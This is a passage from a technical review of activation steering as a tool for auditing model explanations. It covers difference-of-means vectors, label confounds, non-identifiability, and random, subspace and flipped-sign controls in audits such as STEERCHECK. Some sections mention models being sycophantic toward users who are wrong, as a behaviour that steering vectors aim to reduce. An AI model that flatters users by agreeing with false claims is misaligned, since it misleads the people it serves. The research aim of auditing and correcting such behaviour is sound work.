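Difference of means had the highest average detection score, although its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. It did much worse at steering, where it beat the sparse autoencoders but scored about a quarter as high as asking the model to mention the concept. The gap was more extreme for the linear probe, which nearly tied for first at detection but was close to useless for steering. A direction that reliably indicates a concept may therefore do little when added to the model, so an auditor can't infer from detection alone that the direction influences the model's behavior.

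Some of these rankings have since changed, especially for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled their steering scores by choosing features by their effect on the output. With this change, sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-9B beat the other activation-based methods at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to labelled data and came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a label, so this result is for concepts that the autoencoder captures well, and even then prompting scored higher.

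Optimised vectors have improved as well. Bao and colleagues train the coefficient together with the direction and apply the vector to only a few prompt tokens. Their vectors outperformed those applied to the whole text, which suggests that the earlier poor result of 0.026 was due more to the training recipe than to gradient descent.

Difference of means can also score well above 0.239. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring on a different task, steering responses towards levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies thinking skills from remembering to creating. On the "Understand" level, CAA scored 0.752 and the paper's own optimised method 0.950.

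Prompting can't replace steering in an audit, even though it scores higher, because a model can mention wealth in its explanation simply because the prompt mentions it. Adding a steering vector doesn't change the text the model reads. But the low steering scores mean that if an auditor adds a difference-of-means vector for wealth and the answer stays the same, the vector may just be a poor one.

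## Whether a steering vector isolates a single concept

A changed answer can mislead an auditor as easily as an unchanged one. Suppose an auditor adds a difference-of-means vector for wealth while the model answers the bake sale question, and the model switches from one man to the other. The switch is evidence about wealth only if the vector contains nothing else that could have caused it. If other vectors cause the same switch, the auditor can't claim to have found the model's own representation of wealth. And a vector that represents wealth in the texts used to compute it might do something different on a new question or at a higher coefficient. These problems can occur separately, so each needs its own test.

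### Unwanted ingredients

In the worked example, the vector is (2,0,2). Suppose the first number still tracks acknowledgement of a cue, but the third now tracks response length. The squared size of the vector is 2² + 0² + 2² = 8, and response length contributes 4, or half. If adding the vector changes the answer, the auditor can't tell which of the two components caused the change.

The simplest remedy is to choose texts so that both groups have the same average length. The third numbers then cancel in the subtraction, leaving (2,0,0). But balancing works only for properties that someone has thought of and can measure. It also changes the sample, since acknowledging a cue takes words and an auditor who discards the longest acknowledgements may be left with unusually terse ones.

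Another remedy is to find a direction for length from separate texts and subtract the vector's component along it. This also gives (2,0,0), but only because the length and acknowledgement directions in the example are at right angles. If they weren't, the subtraction would also remove some of the acknowledgement.

### The label confound

A steering vector that also encodes a preference for a particular answer is especially problematic, because the answer is what the auditor is measuring. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how easily this happens. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, pairs of sentences and asked whether the first entails or contradicts the second. The model correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also incorrectly answered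 that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". It answered "entailment" to almost everything and got none of the 4,957 contradictions right.

Yuan and Vlachos then built a steering vector to fix this. The positive group was 100 contradictions that the model got right with the help of worked examples in the prompt, and the negative group was 100 that it got wrong. Both groups contain the same kind of question, but every right response ended in the word "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment". The difference of means therefore includes the difference between the two words, and perhaps little else. This problem, the label confound, arises whenever a model's wrong answers are all the same.

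When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector at layer 13 of 16, with a coefficient of 1.5 and only on contradiction questions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. But a model that always answers "contradiction" would also score 100% on them.

Their cross-rule transfer test distinguishes these possibilities. The researcher finds related questions that have the same possible answers and that the model already gets right at least 95% of the time, then adds the vector as the model answers them all and counts the new errors. A vector that repaired the model's reasoning should do no harm there, while one that merely pushes towards a word will produce that word where it is wrong. On 500 entailment questions, adding the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

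Yuan and Vlachos changed how they built the vector, but this didn't help. When they used the first principal component, which is the direction along which the contrasting activations vary most, accuracy fell to 44.2%. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, cut accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI questions that the model had handled well. When they replaced the answer words with "Yes" and "No", or with "A" and "B", the vector still pointed along the difference between the two answers.

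Two further results suggest that the vector bypassed the model's reasoning. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction", without any steering, produced the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tasks. The vector also corrected every contradiction when Yuan and Vlachos added it only where the model writes its final answer, but none when they added it only during the chain of thought. An auditor who looked only at the final answer would have missed this evidence that the vector bypassed the reasoning.

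The paper is less clear about weaker steering. Yuan and Vlachos write that no coefficient restores accuracy on the contradictions without ruining it on the entailments. Yet their figures show 100% accuracy on the benchmark, which contains both kinds of question, for coefficients from 0.25 to 1, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5. If those figures are right, the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart but was too biased towards one answer. Weak steering towards the other answer word would then improve its accuracy without repairing its reasoning. The main result also covers only one small model, because the other model they tested, from Alibaba's Qwen family, answered only 45.2% of the entailment questions correctly before steering.

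Yuan and Vlachos propose three more repairs but report no results for them. The first is to balance the answers within each group. This requires both successes and failures for each answer, which are scarce when a model gives the same answer to nearly every question. The second is to remove the vector's component along the direction that separates the two answer words. The third is to swap the words in the question templates so that the same logical judgement goes with different words.

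Audits of explanations could easily have the same confound. If a cue always points to option B, the responses that follow the cue all end in B and most of the others don't. The vector for "following the cue" will then partly represent answering B, and will change answers even on questions without a cue. Researchers can prevent this by varying which letter the cue points to, so that each letter is equally common in both groups.

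### Splitting a vector into named parts

Researchers can balance only the properties they know about. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to discover a steering vector's components from the activations. They start from the fact that a difference of means is an average of many individual differences, so it hides how those differences vary. In the worked example, pairing the texts in order gives the differences (2,0,0) and (2,0,4). Their average, (2,0,2), doesn't show that length differed in only one pair.

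They run the positive and negative texts through the model and save the activation at every token of each response. They then match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtract, which cancels most of what the two share. Finally, they train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 16 directions and must rebuild each difference as a sum of about four of them, in positive amounts. In the worked example, two directions would be enough: one for acknowledgement, which appears in both pairs, and one for length, which appears only in the second.

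To name each direction, Hiramatsu and colleagues use it to steer the model's answers to ordinary instructions, then have GPT-5.4 describe how these differ from the unsteered answers. A smaller OpenAI model then checks whether the description also fits the direction's effect on other instructions. The researchers discard directions that fail this check, are unrelated to the positive texts or duplicate another direction.

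They tested this on two contrasts, medical research questions against general instructions and unsafe responses against safe ones. They used two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for a total of eight settings. In one setting, the medical vector split into cell signalling, treatments and procedures, research findings, and diseases and their complications. In another, one of the parts was frequent use of the word "patients". An auditor who didn't know this might wrongly attribute an effect to medical knowledge.

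Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the parts were purer than the original difference-of-means vector by steering with each part on 128 new instructions. A judge model named the most prominent new concept in each response, and they measured how similar the names were to one another, so a vector that always introduces the same concept gets a high score. The parts scored higher on average than the original vector in seven of the eight settings. With Llama at the later layer, for example, the medical vector scored 0.143 and its parts averaged 0.406. In the exception, the original vector for unsafe responses was already fairly pure because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks.

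The unsafe vector also contained parts that worked against the rest of it, such as a tendency to call a request illegal. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of these parts, the model's behaviour changed a lot in one of the four settings and much less in the other three. Judge models had chosen the candidates for removal by their names, so the large change is some evidence that the name was accurate in that setting.

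The method has several weaknesses as a test of whether a vector isolates a single concept. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, did better than the autoencoder in five of the eight settings and found different parts. The autoencoder's parts depend on its random starting point, the sample of texts and the choice of 16 directions. Some of the improvement over the difference of means comes from filtering out the inconsistent directions. Language models did all the naming and scoring, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check the results against. They don't claim to have found the one correct way to divide a vector. An auditor can still treat the parts as possible confounds, balance the texts for each one and rebuild the vector.

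### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if an auditor removes every unwanted concept from a steering vector, other vectors may change the answer in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given one.

Their argument concerns the map from activations to outputs. For small changes, the map is roughly linear:

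change in output scores ≈ c · J · v

Here c is the steering coefficient, v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which a token's score changes as one of those numbers changes. The null space of J is the set of all vectors v₀ for which J · v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to the activation changes no score, so adding it to the steering vector changes nothing either:

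J · (v + v₀) = J · v + J · v₀ = J · v

If the null space contains anything besides the zero vector, then v has infinitely many equivalents, and most of them point in other directions.

For example, suppose a tiny model has one output score, equal to the first number of the activation plus the third, so J is (1,0,1). Adding (2,0,2) raises the score by 4. So does adding (4,0,0), which contains only acknowledgement, (0,0,4), which contains only length, or (2,7,2), whose middle number has no effect on the score. Nobody could tell these four vectors apart by adding them and watching the output.

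The argument is valid, but it rests on two assumptions that matter for real models. The approximation holds only for small changes, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge. A model's vocabulary also usually has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J is not guaranteed to have an exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the observation that large networks are often insensitive to many directions. J also differs between prompts. A vector that has no effect on one question may affect another, so it is harder to find two vectors that are equivalent on every prompt than two that are equivalent on one.

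Their experiments give the argument some support. For five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness, they built difference-of-means vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then added a random vector at right angles to each one and compared the steered texts using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, but with 50 it exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

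The cosine similarity between each difference-of-means vector and the first principal component of the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27 throughout. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

These comparisons are between steered texts, with no unsteered text as a baseline, so two vectors that both did nothing would count as equivalent. This is a concern for the pair that Venkatesh and Kurapath consider most striking, the sentiment vectors in Llama with a similarity of −0.54. If one vector made the text more positive, we would expect a vector pointing largely the other way to make it more negative. Their nearly equal sentiment scores might mean only that neither vector had much effect. The seven vectors that Braun built for each behaviour are better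 evidence that steering vectors are not unique, because they pointed in different directions and did steer the model.

So an auditor who changes an answer with a steering vector shouldn't claim to have found the model's own representation of wealth. The auditor can still claim that adding the vector changed the answer, even though other vectors have the same effect.

The claim that wealth influenced the answer is harder to establish. Whether the other vectors undermine it depends on how they differ from the auditor's. The vector (2,7,2) doesn't, because its extra component has no effect on the score and it would support the same conclusion as (2,0,2). But (4,0,0) and (0,0,4) are also equivalent, and they support opposite conclusions, one about acknowledgement and the other about length. An auditor therefore can't infer the concept from the effect on the output, and needs other evidence that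 the vector represents wealth, such as a contrastive set in which only wealth differs.

Removing a vector can provide some of that evidence, because vectors that are equivalent when added need not be equivalent when removed. In the tiny model, the activation (1,2,1) gives a score of 2. The four vectors then compare as follows:

| Vector | Rise in the score when added | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
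| (2,0,2) | 4 | 0 |
| (4,0,0) | 4 | 1 |
| (0,0,4) | 4 | 1 |
| (2,7,2) | 4 | about 0.74 |

The result of removal depends on both where the activation lies and how the output responds. Removal still doesn't separate acknowledgement from length here, because the activation contains equal amounts of both. It would separate them on activations that contain more of one than the other.

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude more broadly that any method that checks claims about representations only through the model's behaviour has the same limitation. That seems right, but the limitation is less of a problem for an audit of explanations than for a project to map a model's concepts, because the auditor mainly wants to know whether changing a factor changes the answer.

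### Whether the vector fits every case

An auditor usually builds a vector from one set of texts and applies it to another. Braun's thesis describes two signs that a vector is unlikely to work on the new texts, both of which a researcher can compute before steering. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, typically with 250 pairs of texts to build each vector and 500 questions to test it.

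One warning sign is that the differences within pairs point in different directions. Braun subtracts the activations within each pair and measures the cosine similarity between each difference and the final steering vector. In the worked example, the differences (2,0,0) and (2,0,4) have similarities of about 0.71 and 0.95 with the steering vector (2,0,2), averaging 0.83. The other warning sign is that the two groups overlap along the steering direction. Braun projects every activation onto that direction and divides the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups.

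Braun measures how much steering changes the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. On some questions the gap moves the wrong way, and the share of such questions indicates how unreliable the vector is. Higher agreement and better separation predicted more reliable steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and concludes that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a coherent direction. If the pairs differ in many ways, their average may not fit any of them well.

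Low agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a vector, but high agreement is a weaker reason to trust it, because the pairs may all share the same unwanted difference. If both pairs in the example had differed by exactly (2,0,2), the agreement would be 1, and length would still make up half of the vector. Yuan and Vlachos's vector would probably also score high, since the same word always separated the right responses from the wrong ones.

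### Whether the vector means the same at every strength

According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, steering changes both the angle between the activation and the concept direction and the length of the activation. Geometrically, then, a larger steering coefficient does not simply produce more of the same change. Steering methods differ mainly in how they combine the changes in angle and length.

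In the worked example, the activation (1,2,1) has a length of about 2.4 and makes an angle of 55 degrees with the steering direction. Adding the unit vector with a coefficient of 2 increases the length to about 4 and narrows the angle to 30 degrees. With a coefficient of 10, the length is about 11.6 and the angle is 10 degrees. Doubling the coefficient to 20 nearly doubles the length but narrows the angle by only 5 more degrees. Beyond some point, a larger coefficient mostly makes the activation longer, which may affect later layers in ways unrelated to the concept.

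*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) uses gradient descent to construct a counterexample to each of two assumptions. The first, which is part of the hypothesis, is that a concept's intensity corresponds to distance along its direction. The second is the further assumption that adding two directions combines their concepts.

He challenged the assumption about intensity by training a single steering vector that, at each of four strengths, steers for one of four tasks and not for the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. He challenged the assumption about addition by training two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. An auditor who tested either vector alone would not know what the two do together.

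Such vectors could be called artificial, because Hewitt used gradient descent, which can adjust thousands of numbers at once, to find one with exactly this strange behaviour. He sees no reason to consider vectors from difference of means or sparse autoencoders more natural. Averages of activations are odd objects in high-dimensional spaces, he argues, and vectors from gradient descent steer better while keeping the text good. He allows that a suitable definition of naturalness may exist, but says that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should provide one and show that it rules out his examples.

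For audits, his point about performance is not very persuasive, because the vector that steers best need not resemble anything in the model's ordinary processing. A difference-of-means vector has at least one advantage here. The researcher chooses the texts, which then determine the vector, so nobody searches for a vector with a chosen effect. The two groups of activations also necessarily differ along it, on average by its length. This suggests a rough definition of a natural direction as one along which the model's activations on ordinary text vary, and where later layers respond to that variation as they respond to steering. A difference of means satisfies the first condition automatically. The second must be tested, and because of the label confound, the variation may not be in the intended concept.

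Hewitt's examples show that a vector can have several meanings, but they don't show that averaging tends to produce such vectors. The direct evidence on difference-of-means vectors is mixed. Bigelow and colleagues' persona vectors worked steadily within a limited range of coefficients, while Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy in the larger Llama 2 model whether they added or subtracted it. Hewitt accepts that the model may treat some directions linearly in some contexts, but he objects to relying on this without checking. His objection also applies to difference-of-means vectors.

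An auditor can check whether a steering vector isolates a single concept by measuring the intended concept and a few unrelated behaviours at every coefficient, not just the one that gives the clearest result. The distance between the two groups gives a sensible scale for judging the coefficients. In the worked example that distance is about 2.8, so a coefficient of 2 moves an activation by less than the typical gap between real texts, while a coefficient of 20 moves it far outside anything in the data.

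An auditor who adds a wealth vector and a gender vector together to see whether the two factors interact would need to test the sum as a new vector. The same caution applies to methods that clean a vector by subtracting a part, as Hiramatsu and colleagues do, because these methods assume that what remains will behave like the original without that part.

### Reading the vector, or avoiding it

Given these difficulties, it would help to see what a finished vector represents. Activation inversion comes close to this by producing texts that drive the model's activations in the vector's direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write a short passage of this kind. The original model then reads the passage, and the copy's reward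 is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any of the resulting activations. The training uses no human labels. Anyone with access to the original model can check a passage by running it through that model, which isn't possible with a verbal description.

The method was tested on difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench. A judge model that saw eight of the generated passages picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time. With descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to put activations into words, it was right 92.8% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was less accurate with eight samples of the steered model's own output (85.6%) and with the best-matching passages from a collection of ordinary web text (61.4%).

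Asking a judge to pick the concept from ten options is a good way to catch a vector that represents the wrong concept altogether. It is less suited to detecting a mixture, since the judge can pick correctly even if the vector also contains length or hesitation. It can also miss formatting, which can easily slip into a contrastive set unnoticed. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked for passages that activate individual features of a sparse autoencoder, their model failed on 29% of features that concern lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those that concern topics. They tested only one subject model, and they warn that a passage can match a direction closely and still suggest the wrong meaning.

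The remaining option is to intervene on single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of using a constructed vector. Training fixes the direction along which a neuron adds to the residual stream, so a badly balanced contrastive set can't distort it. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a short exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, found that comparing neurons across prompts and then steering them could partly replace a sparse autoencoder. Its author spent about 20 hours on it and is unsure whether the result holds in other settings. An auditor who uses neurons mostly trades one problem for another, because a neuron's direction is the model's own but may not correspond to any single factor that an explanation would name.

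## Controls that show whether a steering effect is specific

Suppose an auditor adds a vector for resisting sycophancy, and the model stops agreeing with users who are wrong. The intended concept may have caused the change, but there are other explanations. Adding any vector of that strength might have disrupted the model enough to change its answers. The vector might contain an artefact of its construction, such as a preference for one answer letter. Or it might have made the model contradict users in general, including those who are right.

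To rule out general disruption, researchers usually also steer with a control vector that should have less effect. The most common choice is a random vector of the same length.

### Why a random direction is a weak control

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a typical case, compares a direction that makes models decline to answer with random directions. Steering with the random directions produced no clear systematic change as the strength increased. The paper calls them a suitable control because they are nearly at right angles to the abstention direction, with cosine similarities of about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

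Comparing a steering vector with a random direction can show only that the vector does more than a direction with no particular meaning. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions, where a random direction often lies fairly close to the fixed one, but only 0.02 in 2,500 dimensions. A random direction in the larger space is therefore nearly at right angles to the steering vector, but also to the directions for an answer letter, for contradicting users, and for almost anything else the model represents. A control that researchers deliberately place at exactly right angles to the steering vector has the same weakness.

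*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that comparing a steering vector only with a random direction can make its effect look more specific than it is. In a Qwen model, a vector for a word task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of equal length. But three structured comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, all larger than the real vector's. In a Llama model, by contrast, the real vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the comparison directions exceeded 0.085.

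Steering with a random direction can also change the measured outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the outcome by 7.8 percentage points at one steering strength. The real vector still clearly outperformed the random one in both steering directions, but the paper warns that a single random direction doesn't show what arbitrary directions do in general.

The number of controls also limits the strength of the evidence. The usual p-value is

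p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of controls)

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) compared the real vector with 48 random directions in two models. None of the random directions had as large an effect as the real vector in either model, so the paper reports p = 0.02, which is about 1/49, the smallest p possible with 48 random directions. The margin was small in both models, with the largest random effects at 13 and 15 on the paper's scale, against 14 and 16 for the real vector.

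### Matching controls by their effect on unrelated text

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed an audit to deal with these problems. They preregistered it, fixing the tests and thresholds before seeing the results.

Their first change is to the way they match the controls to the steering vector. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because the output is sensitive to some directions and nearly indifferent to others. If the random vector happens to do almost nothing, the real one may win simply by being more disruptive. Luo and colleagues therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Matton and colleagues used to measure causal effects:

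KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability after steering, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by p(t). For example, if steering shifts a 50–50 choice between two tokens to about 71–29, the divergence is 0.1.

To match the vectors, the researchers use a set of neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For each vector, they search for the coefficient that brings the average divergence on those prompts to between 0.09 and 0.11. They never consult the behaviour score during this search, so they can't tune a vector to look good.

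For small interventions, the average divergence κ is roughly

κ ≈ ½ · c² · (vᵀFv)

where c is the steering coefficient and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for the steering vector and 0.002 for a random vector of the same length. A coefficient of 1 gives the steering vector a κ of 0.1, while the random vector needs a coefficient of 10. With equal coefficients, the random vector would have had a hundredth of the effect on unrelated text, and the comparison would have been unfair.

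Luo and colleagues measure the match only on the chosen prompts and over 16 tokens, so two vectors that disturb the model equally on those prompts could still differ on others.

### Three families of controls

Luo and colleagues compare the steering vector with three families of control directions.

The random family consists of directions drawn uniformly from the whole activation space. The subspace family consists of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. The subspace family is a stricter control because it shifts the activations in ways they ordinarily vary.

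The flipped-sign family repeats the construction of the steering vector with the labels scrambled. For each control, the researchers take the pair differences dᵢ whose average is the steering vector, flip a coin for each one, reverse it if the coin lands tails, and average again:

v(flipped) = (1/n) · Σ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Randomly flipping the signs of the activation differences keeps the same texts and arithmetic but removes the consistent link between the labels and the differences. If the flipped-sign vectors work as well as the real one, the effect may come from the procedure rather than the concept.

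These families of controls test different things, so a vector can pass one comparison and fail another. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on claims about models' self-explanations, makes the same distinction. It uses random directions that follow the natural spread of the activations to test whether any typical direction moves the output, and shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone is enough to move it.

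### The audit of Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues applied the method to an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 test items and 320 controls per family. They measured the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, which the vector raised by an average of 4.23.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched the vector | Adjusted p | Cosine with the vector at least 0.5 |
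|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .0094 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .0094 | 7.8% |
| Flipped-sign | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .0156 | 25.3% |

The vector significantly outperformed the random and subspace families at the .01 threshold, but not the flipped-sign family. Holm's method adjusts for the three comparisons, here by tripling the smallest p-value, 1/321. With only 100 controls per family, the adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about .03, even if the vector had outperformed every control, so the researchers had to use more.

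They also tested the tail of the results, because a vector can raise the average while making some answers much worse. The tail statistic, the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects (close to the 5th percentile), was −1.5, so at least seven items moved the wrong way by at least 1.5. The tail test failed against all three families, with adjusted p-values between .79 and .97. The overall verdict was negative because the preregistered rule required every test to pass.

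A negative result here does not show that the vector has no specific effect. Nobody knows how large an effect the tail test could have detected. Luo and colleagues did check this for the test of the mean by building artificial vectors with a known cosine similarity to the direction that raises the score fastest. In a version with 100 controls per family, the test detected a similarity of 0.20 but missed 0.15. The real vector's similarity was 0.154, so a negative result from this test is not strong evidence against a specific effect.

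### How much the flipped vectors keep of the original

Some controls in the flipped-sign family were very similar to the steering vector, which may be another reason for the failure against that family. As the last column of the table shows, a quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that matched its effect had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

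To see why this happens, let u be the unit vector along the average difference, so that dᵢ·u is the part of pair i's difference that lies along the steering direction. After the random flips, the part of the new vector along u is

(1/n) · Σ εᵢ (dᵢ·u)

This averages zero over many sets of coin flips, but its typical size is the root mean square of the dᵢ·u, divided by √n. The typical length of the whole flipped vector is the root mean square of the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, also divided by √n. Cosine similarity is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels. The standard deviation of the similarity is therefore roughly

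A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Luo and colleagues propose A as a diagnostic to report with any control of this kind.

If all the differences point the same way, each lies entirely along u, so A is 1. Flipping signs can then only shorten or reverse the average, so every flipped vector points exactly along or against the original unless it cancels to zero. If instead n differences have the same length L and are all at right angles to each other, their average has length L/√n. Each difference then has a component of size L/√n along u, so A is 1/√n, or about 0.09 for 128 pairs. In the Qwen3-14B audit, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58.

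The earlier worked example, with differences (2,0,0) and (2,0,4), gives A ≈ 0.91. Flipping signs can produce only four vectors. Their similarities with the original are 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1, so none of them is close to perpendicular to it.

A very coherent vector is therefore hard to distinguish from its flipped-sign controls, even though coherence is otherwise a good sign. In Braun's experiments, vectors steered more reliably when the pair differences agreed with each other, and greater agreement raises A. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because √n has cancelled. Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of texts, layer and Qwen model, and the standard deviation of the similarity was at least 0.44 in every one.

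They keep their conclusion despite this finding. The flipped-sign p-value is valid if, without the concept, each pair would have been equally likely to point either way, and A doesn't affect that assumption. A shows how many of the controls are really variants of the vector under test.

Luo and colleagues had saved the random seeds, so they could also rebuild all 960 controls and compare each one's similarity to the real vector with its effect. Controls with a similarity near zero produced 29% of the real vector's effect on average. At 0.3 the figure was 73%, at 0.5 it was 85%, and at 0.9 it was 97%. This analysis was not preregistered, and it pools three families of controls that differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that more than a quarter of the effect requires no alignment with the real vector, and that a vector pointing in a noticeably different direction can produce most of the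 effect. The audit is therefore much better evidence that the general direction matters than that the exact direction does.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar ordering on a broader set of behaviours. He tested CAA at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient, with 20 controls of each kind. The CAA vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of effects from random vectors of equal length in 96% of cases, from random vectors matched by KL divergence in 84%, and from flipped-sign vectors in 73%. The flipped-sign vectors had an average effect close to zero, but this is weak reassurance because the effects of vectors pointing along the original and against it cancel out. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive, since 20 controls are too few for a proper significance test.

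### Vectors that passed

If no vector could pass the full set of tests, failing them would be weak evidence against any particular vector. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls with vectors that should pass. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to continue English text in French, using 512 test items and 999 controls per family. The French vectors passed every test in both models, including the tail test. A detoxification vector, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

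This experiment used a different flipped-sign family. The researchers flipped exactly eight pairs in each block of 16, so anything that all the pairs share equally cancels out. Such controls probably keep less of the original vector and are easier to beat, and Luo and colleagues caution that A doesn't carry over to them without a separate analysis. The passes show that a vector can pass the tests, but not that the anti-sycophancy vector was tested against equally difficult controls.

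All three passes are also fragile. They assume that each pair is equally likely to point either way, and none remained robust when the researchers relaxed this assumption to a sensitivity bound of Γ = 1.10. Γ usually limits the odds in such analyses, so 1.10 would allow a chance of up to 52.4% instead of exactly 50%.

### Checks for artefacts and broad tendencies

Reversing the vector is the easiest way to check whether a steering effect comes from disruption. If it does, steering in the opposite direction should disrupt the model in much the same way. In the Qwen3-14B audit, the original vector changed the score by +4.23 and the reversed vector changed it by −3.90. The effect of Raj's hallucination vectors on open-ended writing did not reverse in this way. A judge model gave the unsteered text an average hallucination score of 1.86 out of 4, and the score rose to about 2.08 whether Raj added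 or subtracted the vector.

Reversing a steering vector can't show whether its effect is an artefact of how it was built, because a preference for an answer letter reverses too. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this artefact by keeping the vectors fixed and reassigning the answer letters. They had built the vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With the original letters, the vectors shifted the scores towards the intended answer by 4.63. Under five other assignments, the shift towards the original letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. These figures already had the effect of random directions subtracted, so a random control would not have caught the problem. On another dataset, about moral judgements,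 the shift followed the intended meaning rather than the letters. Yuan and Vlachos's test on questions that the model already answers correctly can catch the same kind of artefact.

To test whether a vector simply makes the model oppose users, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored two models in two ways each, and in all four cases steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy paper would normally report. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score by more than the allowed margin when the user was right, which looks more like contrariness than respect for facts. The way the vector was constructed may partly explain this, because in a set of construction texts they examined, the positive answers all began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes".

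To rule out a rival tendency, the auditor has to steer the model and measure whether that tendency changes. Measuring the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the rival tendency is not enough. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another in 1,176 comparisons, and the similarity between the two vectors was only weakly related to the effect (a rank correlation of 0.29).

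### Checks on new data and on the text itself

An effect may also be limited to the data on which it was found. Luo and colleagues repeated their audit on 1,024 new items based on fact-checking claims. The score moved in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B, but not in the DeepSeek model or Gemma-3-27B. The share of correct answers did not reliably improve in any of the three models, so even in Qwen3-14B the shift in scores rarely changed an answer.

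Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model writes. When Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models, the refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing option but didn't increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern. Explanations are open-ended text, so open-ended results are more relevant to them than multiple-choice results.

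The text must also remain coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence scores averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. If the model can barely write a sentence, its failure to mention a factor in an explanation means little. Steering can also damage abilities that nobody checked. Raj chose coefficients that kept the accuracy loss on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points, yet the same settings lowered accuracy on school-level maths problems by an average of 10.2 points. That estimate rests on only 64 problems, and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

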